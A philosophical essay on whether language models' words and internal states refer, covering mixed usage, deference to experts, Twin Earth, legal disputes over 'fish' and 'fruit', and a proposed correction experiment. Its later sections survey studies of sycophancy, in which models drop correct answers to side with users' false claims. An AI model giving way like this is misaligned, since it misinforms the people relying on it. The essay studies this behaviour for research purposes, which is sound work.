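The claim that a model's words refer is easily confused with the claim that the model itself refers to things by using them. In an example from Green, his neighbour says "That deerhound is beautiful" to draw attention to a dog that is actually a wolfhound. Her words are about deerhounds, but she is referring to the wolfhound. The words on a photocopy also refer, although the photocopier refers to nothing.

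Koch defends the claim only for words. He leaves open whether models themselves refer to nothing or always refer to whatever their words refer to, although he has some sympathy for the second view. Mandelkern and Linzen also limit their claim to words. The interpretationist answer to the problem of new names goes further, because it treats the model itself as an agent that can refer to things.

The third claim is that a model's internal states have content. The photocopier example shows that this doesn't follow from the claim about words. Nor does content require words, since a dog can presumably see that its bowl is empty. The arguments from history are much harder to apply to internal states than to words. People used "arthritis" for a disease in the training text, but the vector that a probe reads wasn't in that text and nobody ever used it to refer to anything, so it has no earlier reference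 to inherit. Any content it has must come from something else, such as the information it carries, how the network uses it and what would count as an error.

A model's sentence "Arthritis can occur in the thigh" could therefore be false of the disease even if the internal state that produced it accurately records what some patients say.

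## Whose usage fixes the referent when usage is mixed

If a model's word "arthritis" refers to whatever the same word referred to in the training text, it matters who wrote that text. Doctors use the word for an ailment of the joints, but some lay people use it for any ache in the limbs. Other words vary with place or period. "Boot" can mean part of a car in London but not in Toronto, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that "awful" and "bully" have changed meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities. They add that this could make its reference indeterminate, meaning that nothing settles which of several candidates a word stands for. They think the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

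Some of this variation doesn't change what a word refers to. A patient who writes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and who would accept a doctor's correction, has made a mistake about the disease without giving the word a second meaning, and the same would be true of a million patients like him. The referent is harder to settle when writers don't rely on doctors at all, or when the experts themselves use a word in more than one way.

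### Water and oxygen

Ostertag argues that a word's history can fail to determine what it refers to even when everyone uses it the same way. He is arguing against what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's history is enough to explain what it refers to, whatever its users intend or can recognise. He finds this view in Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, though he grants that they never explicitly endorse it.

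His argument starts from a theory of explanation on which "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", and a good answer must cite a difference between the two cases. Suppose John has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and José and Maryan don't. If only John had untreated syphilis, that explains why he has paresis and they don't. The difference doesn't have to guarantee the result, so the explanation holds even though only one untreated case in ten leads to paresis.

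"Water" refers to H2O rather than to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, because people on Earth were in contact with H2O throughout the history of their word and never came across XYZ. But this history of contact doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. Every molecule of H2O contains an oxygen atom, so people were also in contact with oxygen whenever they used the word for something in a lake or a glass. Going back to the first use of the word doesn't help, because that sample contained oxygen too.

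Ostertag then asks whether deference could supply the missing difference. The whole community can't defer to itself, so he turns to the chemists and tries three versions of the idea:

1. Chemists use "water" just when they are in the presence of H2O. This fails because on all those occasions they are in the presence of oxygen too.
2. Chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H2O, and they don't use it only in the presence of pure oxygen. This does distinguish the two, but it isn't true, because a chemist who asks for a glass of drinking water is asking for something impure.
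3. Chemists follow the strict rule in scientific exchanges, and other people defer only to what they say there. This allows for the glass of drinking water. But it needs an explanation of how people who know no chemistry manage to defer to a chemist's scientific remarks and not to her remarks at lunch. A naive externalist can't appeal to what those people believe or can recognise.

Usage varies even in scientific exchanges. Ostertag quotes an example from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. A chemist who wants a warm water bath to keep a reaction at a steady temperature is asking for something that is mostly H2O, with the usual mixture of isotopes (atoms of the same element that differ in mass). If her experiment's result depends on the isotopes, her colleagues will take a request for water differently. Weisberg's *Water is not H2O* (2006) attacks what he calls the coordination principle, the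 assumption that everyday kinds and scientific kinds match one to one. He says that chemists use more elaborate terms when they need to avoid ambiguity, and that none of these terms corresponds to the ordinary word "water". Needham (2000) points out another ambiguity. Ice is water if the word stands for a substance in any state, but not if it stands for a liquid.

A defender of naive externalism might say that nobody asked about oxygen, and that an answer to a simple question needn't settle every possible comparison. Ostertag replies that the answer stops explaining anything once people notice that it applies equally well to oxygen.

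His argument succeeds against a history that consists only of contact with a substance. It is weaker if the history also includes what people refuse to call water. Air contains oxygen, but nobody calls dry air water. This difference in usage existed long before chemistry, and no individual has to know about it. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that a speaker needs the ability to recognise what a word stands for, but they could still let the community's ability count. Much of the pattern also survives in text, since people write that water contains oxygen and that fish can suffocate in water with too little oxygen. Those sentences would make no sense if "water" meant oxygen. Still, the pattern may not pick out exactly H2O, because people also refuse to call tea water.

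### One name and millions of bearers

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a person associates with it, even if much of that information is false. This rule could choose among candidate referents when usage is mixed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain it with the idea of a mental file that holds the information. Someone who learns that Peano was Italian and that he was a mathematician puts both facts in the same file. Cappelen and Dever extend the rule to AI systems, with the information supplied in training taking the place of what a person has learned. Evans explained the reference of "Madagascar" in a similar way.

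The rule works well for a model that has read a great deal about Peano, since most of what people wrote under his name goes back to him, and a few errors don't change the referent. It works less well for Luke, who has read only that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. That information arguably goes back to Gödel, so the rule may give Luke's word the wrong referent.

Mixed usage causes a further problem because dominance depends on the proportions of different uses in the training text. Suppose a developer added a million pages of British car manuals to that text. If the rule assigned a single source to each spelling, the manuals could change what "boot" refers to even when a Canadian asks the model about hiking.

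Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise an objection of this kind. They say a model has just one vector for the name "Muhammad", even though millions of people have that name. If none of these people is the dominant source of the information, the rule gives the name no referent. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the model refers to him whenever it uses the name, even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

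This assumes that a model keeps one file for each spelling. On Kaplan's view, two people called Alfred have different names that are spelled the same, and a person who knows both keeps what she knows about each one separate. Whether a model can do the same depends on what happens to the vector for that spelling after the network looks it up.

### "Bat" from one layer to the next

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true of the network's initial vector for the word, but not of the vectors in later layers, which also depend on the earlier tokens.

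Beyond the input, a word's vector depends on its context, and we can check this without looking inside the network. Suppose a text predictor receives "The batsman picked up his bat" and, separately, "The zoologist let go of the bat". In both cases it calculates the next-token probabilities in the same way from the last layer's vector at "bat", so if the probabilities differ, the vectors must differ too. Any competent predictor will give different probabilities after these two sentences.

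But two vectors could differ because the rest of the sentence is different, even if "bat" means the same thing in both. The clusters that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT are better evidence, because they matched the senses of an ambiguous word. BERT is an old model that reads text in both directions, so it could use the words on either side. A model that predicts the next token can use only the earlier words when it computes the vector at "bat". In "The bat flew out of the cave", the clue comes after "bat", so only the vectors for later words can reflect it.

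These findings answer part of the objection. If a model's states for the animal and for the equipment form separate groups, each group can have its own dominant source, and the same could hold for the boxer and other well-known people with his name. The customer with the credit score is a harder case because the training text may contain nothing about him, leaving the model with only the information in the conversation. Cappelen and Dever's rule, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote it, covers only information from training, so it would have to cover information from the conversation too.

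Separate groups of states also don't show what each group refers to. A model trained on Twin Earth would have the same group of states for "water" as a model trained here. The animal and the equipment are also easy to separate, because people write about them in different ways. But doctors and lay people both write about arthritis in connection with pain, stiffness and old age. Finding out whether a given model distinguishes their uses of the word would take a separate experiment.

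Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger case when the context contains no clue. Suppose a model produces "A bat is stuck in the window" with nothing before it. A person who wrote this sentence would normally have one kind of bat in mind. The model might continue with "It was flapping its wings" or "Someone must have thrown it", and the continuation can depend on a random choice among likely tokens. Unless the model's internal state already favoured one continuation, nothing determined which kind of bat the first sentence was about when the model produced it.

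### What people call water

People's use of natural-kind words is mixed too. If "water" meant H2O to them, whether they call a liquid "water" should depend mainly on how much H2O they think it contains. Malt (1994) tested this in four experiments with 159 undergraduates, reported in *Water Is Not H2O*. Participants estimated how much H2O various liquids contain. People normally call salt water "water" but don't call tea that, yet participants on average put tea at 91% H2O and salt water at 83%, according to Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) in *Water is and is not H2O*.

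Malt found that neither the presence nor the proportion of H2O accounted well for which liquids people call water. Further ratings of how typical and similar the liquids were suggested that their use, location and source may also matter. The comparison with tea isn't decisive on its own, since people may avoid calling tea "water" simply because "tea" is more informative, just as they seldom call a poodle an animal.

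Tobia and colleagues asked 600 people online about Twin Earth cases and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a liquid that resembles water in every way but isn't H2O, and others read similar stories about gold or tigers. They could answer that the thing belongs to the familiar kind, that it doesn't, or that it does in one sense but not in another.

| | Belongs | Does not belong | Belongs in one sense only |
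|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Only a quarter of the participants in the water group chose Putnam's answer, that the liquid isn't water. When the liquid neither looked like water nor was safe to drink, 81% chose that answer.

People may have chosen the two-senses answer because it let them agree with both sides. To avoid this, Tobia and colleagues asked another 182 people to rate its two parts separately from 1 to 7. About half of them read about something that looked just like the familiar kind. On average, this group gave 4.73 to the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to that kind and 4.39 to the claim that there is a sense in which it doesn't. Both averages are reliably but only slightly above the midpoint of 4, and they could result from two groups of people disagreeing with each other.

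Another experiment varied the setting. In one story, a university department had to provide students with water for a practical science test. In another, a town prohibited building home pools of water without approval. Participants were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water in the town story than in the university story. Stories about gold and tigers showed the same pattern, as did a story about genetically modified salmon given to 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale.

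Putnam could say that ordinary verdicts don't settle what "water" refers to, since everyone in London in 1750 would have been wrong about a glass of XYZ. But they would have been wrong because they didn't know what was in the glass. The participants in these experiments knew that the liquid wasn't H2O, and many still thought there was a sense in which it was water, so teaching them more chemistry would not remove that sense.

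### Whale oil and tomatoes

Courts sometimes have to choose between two usages of a word to decide whether someone owes money. In 1818, a New York law required inspectors to check all fish oil sold in the state. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and an inspector, James Maurice, sued him for the penalty of $25 a barrel. Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man." According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, the jury took 15 minutes to find for the inspector.

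Burnett (2009), a historian who wrote a book about the trial, says the jurors had to rule on whether a whale is a fish. The Historical Society describes the narrower issue of whether a whale was a fish within the meaning of the inspection law. If the jury was deciding what whales are, either the jury or Mitchill was wrong, but if it was deciding what the law covered, both could be right, because the legislature might have used "fish" the way oil merchants did. The judge later took the narrower view. While Judd's request for a new trial was pending, the legislature limited inspection to fish liver oil, and the judge inferred that the earlier law had covered whale oil.

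The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). An 1883 tariff law put a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit. The Nix family, who had imported tomatoes from the West Indies, sued to recover the duty they had paid. Their lawyer read out dictionary definitions and called two witnesses who had each sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years. Neither thought the words had a special meaning in the trade.

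In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, like cucumbers, beans and peas. But he wrote that in common speech they are vegetables, because people eat them with the main part of dinner and not as dessert. The Court had no evidence that the word had a special meaning in the trade, so it applied the ordinary one. According to Counsel Stack's *Nix v. Hedden*, the lower court had also relied on what "vegetable" covered in "this particular community".

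Both courts held that the experts' usage wasn't the relevant one for a law about trade, without holding that the experts were wrong about whales or tomatoes. Botanists' usage would have applied if "fruit" had appeared in a botany exam, and merchants' usage would have applied if the witnesses had described a special trade meaning. A text's purpose and audience can therefore determine which usage applies without making one group the authority on a word everywhere.

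When an importer asks a model about the tariff of 1883, the question can indicate whose usage of "fruit" applies, much as a legislature's purpose can for a statute. "Is a tomato a fruit?", asked without context, gives no such indication, and the model has no legislative purpose to consult instead.

### Words that don't trace back to a thing

The case for inherited reference is strongest for names and words for natural kinds. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think that the argument from history applies only to a "narrow class" of expressions like these. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" have histories too, but those histories don't lead back to a thing that somebody could have pointed at. Baggio and Murphy think they lead back to concepts people use to organise information. "Here" and "now" need a speaker who is somewhere at some time, and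 it is unclear where a model is. "Us" and "them" often depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

The point about "here" holds even if everyone agrees on how to use the word, because its users need a location as well as a rule. The same goes for pronouns. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the rules of English allow "she" to refer to either woman. The point about "democracy" counts against causal-chain accounts of reference more than against deference. Burge's arguments cover sofas as well as arthritis, and they require a shared standard of usage, not a sample with a hidden structure. A speaker could rely on political scientists for "democracy" in the same way, if political scientists agreed on what it meant.

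Baggio and Murphy also object that "speech community" is too vague to explain what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they use the term in an idealised way. Baggio and Murphy argue that only people, with their intentions and models of the world, refer to things, and that strictly speaking a language model's words don't refer at all. They still want readers to be able to check a model's statements for truth, and suggest that its summary of physics papers can be about electrons even if the model can't refer to them. But knowing what a text is about isn't enough to check whether it's true. A reader who knows that "Tomatoes are vegetables" is about tomatoes still has to choose between the cook's usage of "vegetable" and the botanist's.

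### Context, community or no single referent

When usage is mixed, a word's referent could vary with the context. "Boot" in a model's answer would then refer to part of a car if the user had asked in British English about luggage, and "fruit" would have its botanical sense in a botany lesson. This fits both what people do in Tobia and colleagues' experiments and how a model's states vary with the surrounding words. But context can't settle the referent when it contains no clue. It can also conflict with what the speaker had in mind, as it did when Sita mistook sports equipment for a flying mammal and called it a bat. Similarly, a model's internal state might favour one sense while the conversation favours another, and we would then need a way to decide which sense fixes the referent.

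Another way to settle mixed usage is to assign each use of a word to a community and let that community's practice fix the referent. This suits "arthritis" well. Lay people who defer to doctors belong to the same community as the doctors, so their mistakes don't change what the word means there, while a group that consistently uses the word more widely has its own meaning for it. But people belong to several communities, and a model's output can draw on all of them at once. A sentence about arthritis might take its vocabulary from medical journals and its claim that the disease can occur in the thigh from a family's letters. Unless something in the conversation ties the sentence to one of these communities, the choice between them looks arbitrary.

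The remaining option is to accept that some words in a model's output have no single referent. This isn't unique to models. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte holds that "water" was once vague, and that when people began to count heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, as water, they made the word more precise rather than discovering that heavy water had been water all along. Massimi (2012) raises a difficulty for his account in *Dwatery ocean*.

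Indeterminacy doesn't have to make a sentence meaningless. If $C$ is the set of extensions that usage leaves open for a word, a common proposal is

$$\text{a sentence is determinately true} \iff \text{it is true on every extension in } C$$

and determinately false if it is false on every one of them. Suppose usage leaves open whether "arthritis" covers only ailments of the joints or other ailments of the limbs as well. "Arthritis can occur in the knee" is true either way. "Arthritis can occur in the thigh" is true on the wide reading and false on the narrow one, so it is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

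A researcher who labels that sentence false when fitting a probe has chosen the doctors' usage over the family's. If the probe gives the sentence a high value, it may have detected a state that tracks either lay opinion or the truth about the wider class of ailments.

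## Whether models accept correction from the right speakers

Burge's patient stopped saying that he had arthritis in his thigh once his doctor corrected him. If deference includes a readiness to accept correction from those who know, we can test a language model for it by correcting the model and seeing how its answers change. The test would show whether the model relies on competent speakers as patients rely on doctors. It wouldn't settle whether the model's words refer, since people who refuse correction seem to refer as well.

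Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call for sustained experiments on whether models can interact deferentially with human speakers. They also report Butlin's view that models already defer, because training adjusts their use of words to fit the human usage in the training text. If so, such experiments would be unnecessary. But training fits a model to everyone's usage, roughly in proportion to how much they wrote. A family that writes constantly about the arthritis in their thighs has more influence on the model than a doctor who writes little, whereas the patient gave priority to his doctor's usage.

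### An experiment with one word

Suppose a model calls pain in someone's thigh muscle "arthritis", and someone offers a correction. In one version, a doctor explains that the word covers only inflammation of the joints. In another, a layperson insists that it covers any ache in old age. In a third, a doctor mistakenly says that it covers only the hands.

A speaker who defers to doctors should accept the first correction and reject the second. The third is harder to score because a patient with nothing else to go on would reasonably believe the mistaken doctor. Giving way would be a failure, though, if several doctors had already agreed on the usual definition, since the patient would then be following one person instead of medical usage.

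| What happens | Speaker who defers to doctors | Speaker who follows whoever spoke last | Speaker who never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor gives the correct usage | Changes | Changes | No change |
| A lay person gives a wrong usage | No change | Changes | No change |
| A doctor corrects the speaker, then a lay person objects | Keeps the doctor's usage | Adopts the lay usage | No change |
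| Several doctors agree, then a mistaken doctor objects | Keeps the shared usage | Adopts the mistaken usage | No change |

The experimenter would also need to try new cases, to rule out a model that only repeats the doctor's sentence. After the doctor's correction, the model should apply "arthritis" to a swollen knee and to gout, but not to a torn calf muscle. The experimenter should also ask separately what is wrong with the thigh, without using the word "arthritis". If the model changes its use of the word but keeps its diagnosis, it has deferred about the word, whereas if it changes the diagnosis, it has at least accepted a claim about the patient.

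A current model was probably trained on a great deal of medical writing, so its agreement with a doctor about "arthritis" may just reflect that training. A better test would use an obscure technical term, or one that specialists introduced after the model was trained.

### Who can change a model's answer

The available studies resemble parts of this design, but they concern facts. They show whose claims can make a model drop an answer, which is evidence about epistemic deference. None of them corrects a model's use of a word and then checks how the model uses it afterwards.

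Most studies of whether models accept correction grew out of research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user's wrong claim. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people rate answers higher when they agree with the user, and that models trained to predict those ratings also score such answers higher. Many researchers concluded that models give way because developers train them to win approval.

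Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked whether the user has any special influence on a model's answers. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied the source it was attributed to. Claims from apparently credible sources, such as experts and textbooks, changed answers far more often than the user's belief did. The user's belief had more effect than the opinion of an unnamed friend or stranger. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher past accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%).

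In another version, a user and a source such as a university professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy. Shapira and colleagues varied which statement came first, so a preference for the last speaker can't explain the pattern. This result is the closest to the third row of the table, although the professor was wrong too.

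In a further, less encouraging comparison, the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and on these the suggestion it was given was correct. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. A speaker who defers to the right people would rarely adopt the user's suggestion and usually adopt the credible source's. Sonnet 5 instead usually adopts both, while Opus 5 usually keeps its own answer, even when a credible source could have corrected it.

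*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of the mistaken expert. The researchers ran five open models (whose weights anyone can download) on 500 medical questions, in 1.2 million trials. In each trial, a user who said they were a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a lay person made a false medical claim. The user made the claim either with the question or as an objection after the model had answered correctly. The table gives the share of trials in which the model gave way.

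| User's stated role | Claim made with the question | Claim made as an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

Physicians had more influence than lay people, but medical students had nearly as much as physicians and more than nurses, which is hard to explain as deference to competence. Still, the models usually kept the correct answer when a physician gave a wrong one. A speaker who relies on medicine as a whole would do this, but so would one who is merely stubborn. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the physicians were never right.

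Two other studies found that a user's claim to expertise makes little difference to models' answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and this rate differed by at most 4.4% for any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be advanced. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. Accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points depending on whether the user claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise or none.

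The conflict with Ping and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They report that physicians had 2.62 times the odds of lay people of making a model drop its answer, but the rates in their table differ by only about four percentage points. The odds ratio is large because models seldom dropped their answers. Some models did respond strongly to the title of physician. One version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped its answer after 20.81% of physicians' objections and 9.78% of lay people's.

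Seo and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell more when the user presented a wrong answer as a shared view than when the user attributed it to an expert. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", with a wrong answer in place of X, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the same answer to an expert in the area lowered accuracy by 16 points. They caution that the "we" wording may change the task, because the model may be continuing a conversation in which it has already agreed. If so, the result is weak evidence about whom models trust.

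The study also tested correct suggestions. When a model had first answered wrongly and the user suggested the right answer, it switched to that answer about 53% of the time. When the model had been right and the user suggested a wrong answer, it ended up wrong about 20% of the time. Models are probably less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, which alone would make the wrong ones easier to change, so the difference may not show a preference for good corrections.

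### Expert and lay usage of the same word

A model can't give experts' usage priority unless it distinguishes that usage from everyone else's. Scientists call a well-tested body of explanation a "theory", while other people often use the word for a guess. Botanists count bananas and tomatoes as berries but not strawberries, while most shoppers do the reverse. A model that distinguishes the two usages of "berry" would exclude strawberries in a botany exam and include them in a recipe for mixed berries. If it also deferred to botanists, a botanist's correction would change its exam answers but not the recipe.

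Direct tests with words like these are hard to find. The nearest is in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024), which examined words with both a specialist and a general sense, such as "party", which in a contract means a person or group bound by it but elsewhere can mean a celebration. The researchers chose five such words for each field, collected sentences using each sense, and measured how similar a model's internal vectors for the word were within and across senses. They found high similarity across senses and concluded that models are weak at recognising how usage differs between fields.

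The conclusion goes further than the measurement, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in a small way that the rest of the network uses. A researcher could test for such a difference by fitting a probe to tell the senses apart, or by checking whether the model continues the two kinds of sentence differently. The models are also old. The two senses of "party" are as easy to separate as those of "bat", so we would learn little about "arthritis" even if a model separated them.

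One of Seo and colleagues' questions comes close to testing how models apply a word. They asked "What sort of creature is the water moccasin?" and found that, across all models and wordings, 84.4% of responses switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user's suggestion. They explain that on questions like this the suggestion sometimes named a category at the wrong level, such as snake, reptile or viper. But a water moccasin is all three, so a model that accepts one of these labels may miss the expected answer without misapplying a word. To test usage, the suggestion would have to be a word that is false of the animal, such as "lizard".

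### Two explanations for giving way

A model that gives way to a user who knows nothing about the subject may have no disposition to defer to experts. It would then accept a doctor's correction only because it accepts anyone's. But it may also have a disposition to defer to experts that training to please users could be hiding, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped.

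Millière and Buckner give a general reason to take the second explanation seriously. They distinguish performance on a task from the competence behind it, and point out that failures can come from factors unrelated to the ability in question. But we could explain away any failure this way, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts that models will defer selectively once the interference is gone.

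One way to check is to look at models before developers train them to be helpful. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages, from the raw text predictor, or base model, to the released chatbot. Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because a model that is very sure of its answer may keep it despite being strongly influenced. They therefore measured the influence separately. If $p(a)$ is the probability of the model's own answer and $p(x)$ the probability of the suggested one, then

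$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap before the claim} - \text{gap after the claim}$$

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and another answer 0.1. The gap between their log probabilities is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A professor then endorses the other answer, and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.3. This reduces the gap by about 1.6, to about 0.5, but the model's original answer is still more probable. The same reduction would have changed the answer of a model that started with a gap of 1.

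A professor's claim moved every base model more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind on four sets of questions, and the difference had the same direction in the base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. So models are somewhat sensitive to who is speaking before anyone trains them for approval.

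The sensitivity is weak, though. Merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement. In base models, the endorsement raised the odds of the suggested answer against the model's own by a factor of only about 2.7 compared with a bare mention. The user's insistence had more effect than the professor's endorsement. A text predictor could also learn to give more weight to a professor's answer just because professors' answers are more often accepted in human writing.

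Yao and colleagues tested how models respond when a user objects to an answer they have already given. The user's message, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gave no reason and named no alternative. The three base models the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, and the released models dropped more than half of their weakly held ones. When the user instead responded by proposing a specific wrong answer, the trained models adopted it in 61% to 100% of all cases.

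The masking explanation predicts roughly this pattern, in which a habit of giving way covers a weak ranking of sources. But training for approval may not be the only cause of the habit. In the Tülu 3 family of models, the habit was strongest after training on example conversations, and later training on people's preferences reduced it. The examples may have taught the models to apologise and change their answers when somebody objects.

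The masking explanation fits less well with another experiment. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that only factual correctness would count. A user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, although separate checks showed that the models could follow the instructions about who would see the answer. This counts against the idea that models give way to win approval in the current conversation, but not against the idea that training gave them a habit of giving way regardless of who will see the answer.

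They also tried to remove the habit from two smaller open models by finding 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to giving way to users and setting them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often and kept their general abilities largely intact. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these sources were correcting a real mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same.

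If models had a separate disposition to defer to experts, hidden by a habit of pleasing users, we might have expected it to survive the operation. Instead, the two seem to share some mechanisms. The result isn't decisive, because a crude operation can damage a disposition along with whatever hides it. The relevant question is whether experts had more influence relative to users after the operation than before.

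To decide between the two explanations, researchers could run the experiment with one word on a base model and on a chatbot made from it. They could present the conversation to the base model as a transcript to continue. For each model they would compare the push from an expert's correct definition with the push from a lay person's wrong one, using cases where the model was equally sure of its own usage:

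$$\text{selectivity} = \text{push from expert} - \text{push from lay person}$$

A model that accepts correction more readily from experts than from lay people could just be inclined to believe people with titles. To show semantic deference, it would also have to apply the expert's usage to new cases and keep it when a lay person objected.

If the masking explanation is right, the base model will pass this test and the chatbot will do worse. If further training then removes only the chatbot's habit of giving way, the lay person's influence will fall sharply while the expert's remains. But if the base model accepts either definition equally readily, or if the chatbot becomes equally unresponsive to both speakers once the habit is removed, the better explanation is that the model never had a disposition to defer to experts about words.

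## The argument from competent speech to the world

A model could ignore every correction a doctor offers and still contain a state that follows doctors' verdicts, because it learned from a great deal of medical writing. According to the deference proposal, that state would be about arthritis and not merely about doctors. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Competent speakers' words refer to things in the world.
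2. The model has an internal state that follows these speakers' verdict on a sentence.
3. That state takes its content from the sentence they judge.
4. So the state represents whether the world is as the sentence says.

The state could be wrong even if the conclusion is true. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" represents the tank as full even when the tank is empty. Likewise, a state about arthritis would be mistaken if it had a high value for a false sentence about the disease.

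Premise 1 is the least problematic. It fails for words that refer to nothing, such as "phlogiston", and it needs qualifying where usage is mixed. But even sceptics about language models accept it for "elm" and "arthritis". Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, deny that a model's words refer but do not dispute that a botanist's do.

### What people write and what they would say if asked

Premise 2 is harder to defend because people often write things they don't believe. A novelist describes a sleeping dragon, a guest praises a dinner she disliked, and a timber merchant advertises beech as elm. If asked for an honest answer, all three would say that what they wrote was false. People also rarely write down what everybody knows. Hardly anyone has written that a grown elm weighs more than a piano, though every botanist would agree. A state that tracked how often people write a sentence would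 therefore be a poor guide to their verdict on whether it is true.

However, the guest may also write to her sister that the fish was cold. Keeping track of what she thought of the dinner, as well as whom she was writing to, would help predict both letters. So training on text could favour an internal state that represents what writers believe, separate from what they say. This shows only that such a state would be useful, but the role-play experiments by von Klinski and colleagues give some evidence that models have something like it.

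Premise 2 requires more than that. The state would have to follow doctors on arthritis and botanists on elms, and cover sentences that no expert has ever considered. The experiments on correction suggest that models give experts' claims only a little more weight than other people's. It seems safest to treat the premise as a claim about particular sentences. It is plausible for "the earth goes round the sun", but much less certain for sentences on which experts and lay people would disagree.

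### Experts as instruments

If premise 2 holds for some sentence about elms, then by premise 3 the state is about elms. The best case for premise 3 comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Fodor held an informational theory of content, on which what a thought is about depends on what it reliably varies with. Putnam's elm speaker is a problem for this theory. *Rev*, a review of the book on LINGUIST List, explains that the expert's ability to tell the trees apart determines when the speaker's thought is true, but a theory about what a person's own thoughts vary with seems unable to account for the role of somebody else's abilities.

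Fodor's solution was to treat experts as instruments. A person who can't recognise elms can detect them by asking a botanist, just as he can detect bacteria by using a microscope. He points at a tree, asks, and thinks "elm" only if the botanist says it is one, so his thoughts vary with elms. On this view deference is a way of finding things out, and a theory of content needs no special rule for it. The comparison with instruments also answers the suggestion that the speaker is thinking about botanists, since a nurse who reads a thermometer forms a belief about the patient's temperature, not just about the thermometer.

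For a text-trained model, the argument is that the model's state varies with botanists' verdicts, which vary with elms, so the state indirectly detects elms.

A text-trained model is less able than Putnam's speaker to check what experts say. The speaker can take a botanist to a particular tree, and if he doubts her, he can check her answers against a field guide and the leaves. The model can only compare what one person wrote with what another wrote. This matters less for general claims, since most people who know that elm leaves are lopsided at the base learned it from a book.

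A more serious difference is in how the readings are used. What someone learns from a thermometer's display depends on what they do with it. The nurse uses it to learn about a fever, while an engineer testing a batch of thermometers looks at the same displays to learn about the thermometers. During training on text, a network's internal states persist if they help predict what people write, so the network looks more like the engineer than the nurse.

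### Elms or sentences about elms

Several steps lie between an elm and the model's state. Light from the tree reaches a botanist, she judges that it is an elm, she writes a sentence, software cuts the sentence into tokens, and the network computes a vector from them. The state carries information about every step. To solve what philosophers call the problem of distance, a causal theory of content has to explain why the state represents the tree and not something nearer, such as the sentence.

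The problem of distance is easy to confuse with another problem for causal theories, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with a frog. Flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Flies and bees are rival causes at the same distance from the frog. The problem of distance would remain even if no bee ever came near, because the state also carries information about the pattern of light that each fly casts on the frog's eye.

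For perception, one common answer is that the far cause is more constant than the near ones. The pattern of light from an elm changes with the season and the viewing angle, while the observer's state stays the same, so the state matches the tree better than any one pattern. Similarly, if many different sentences, in English and in Portuguese, lead a model to the same state, that would show that the state doesn't represent any one sentence.

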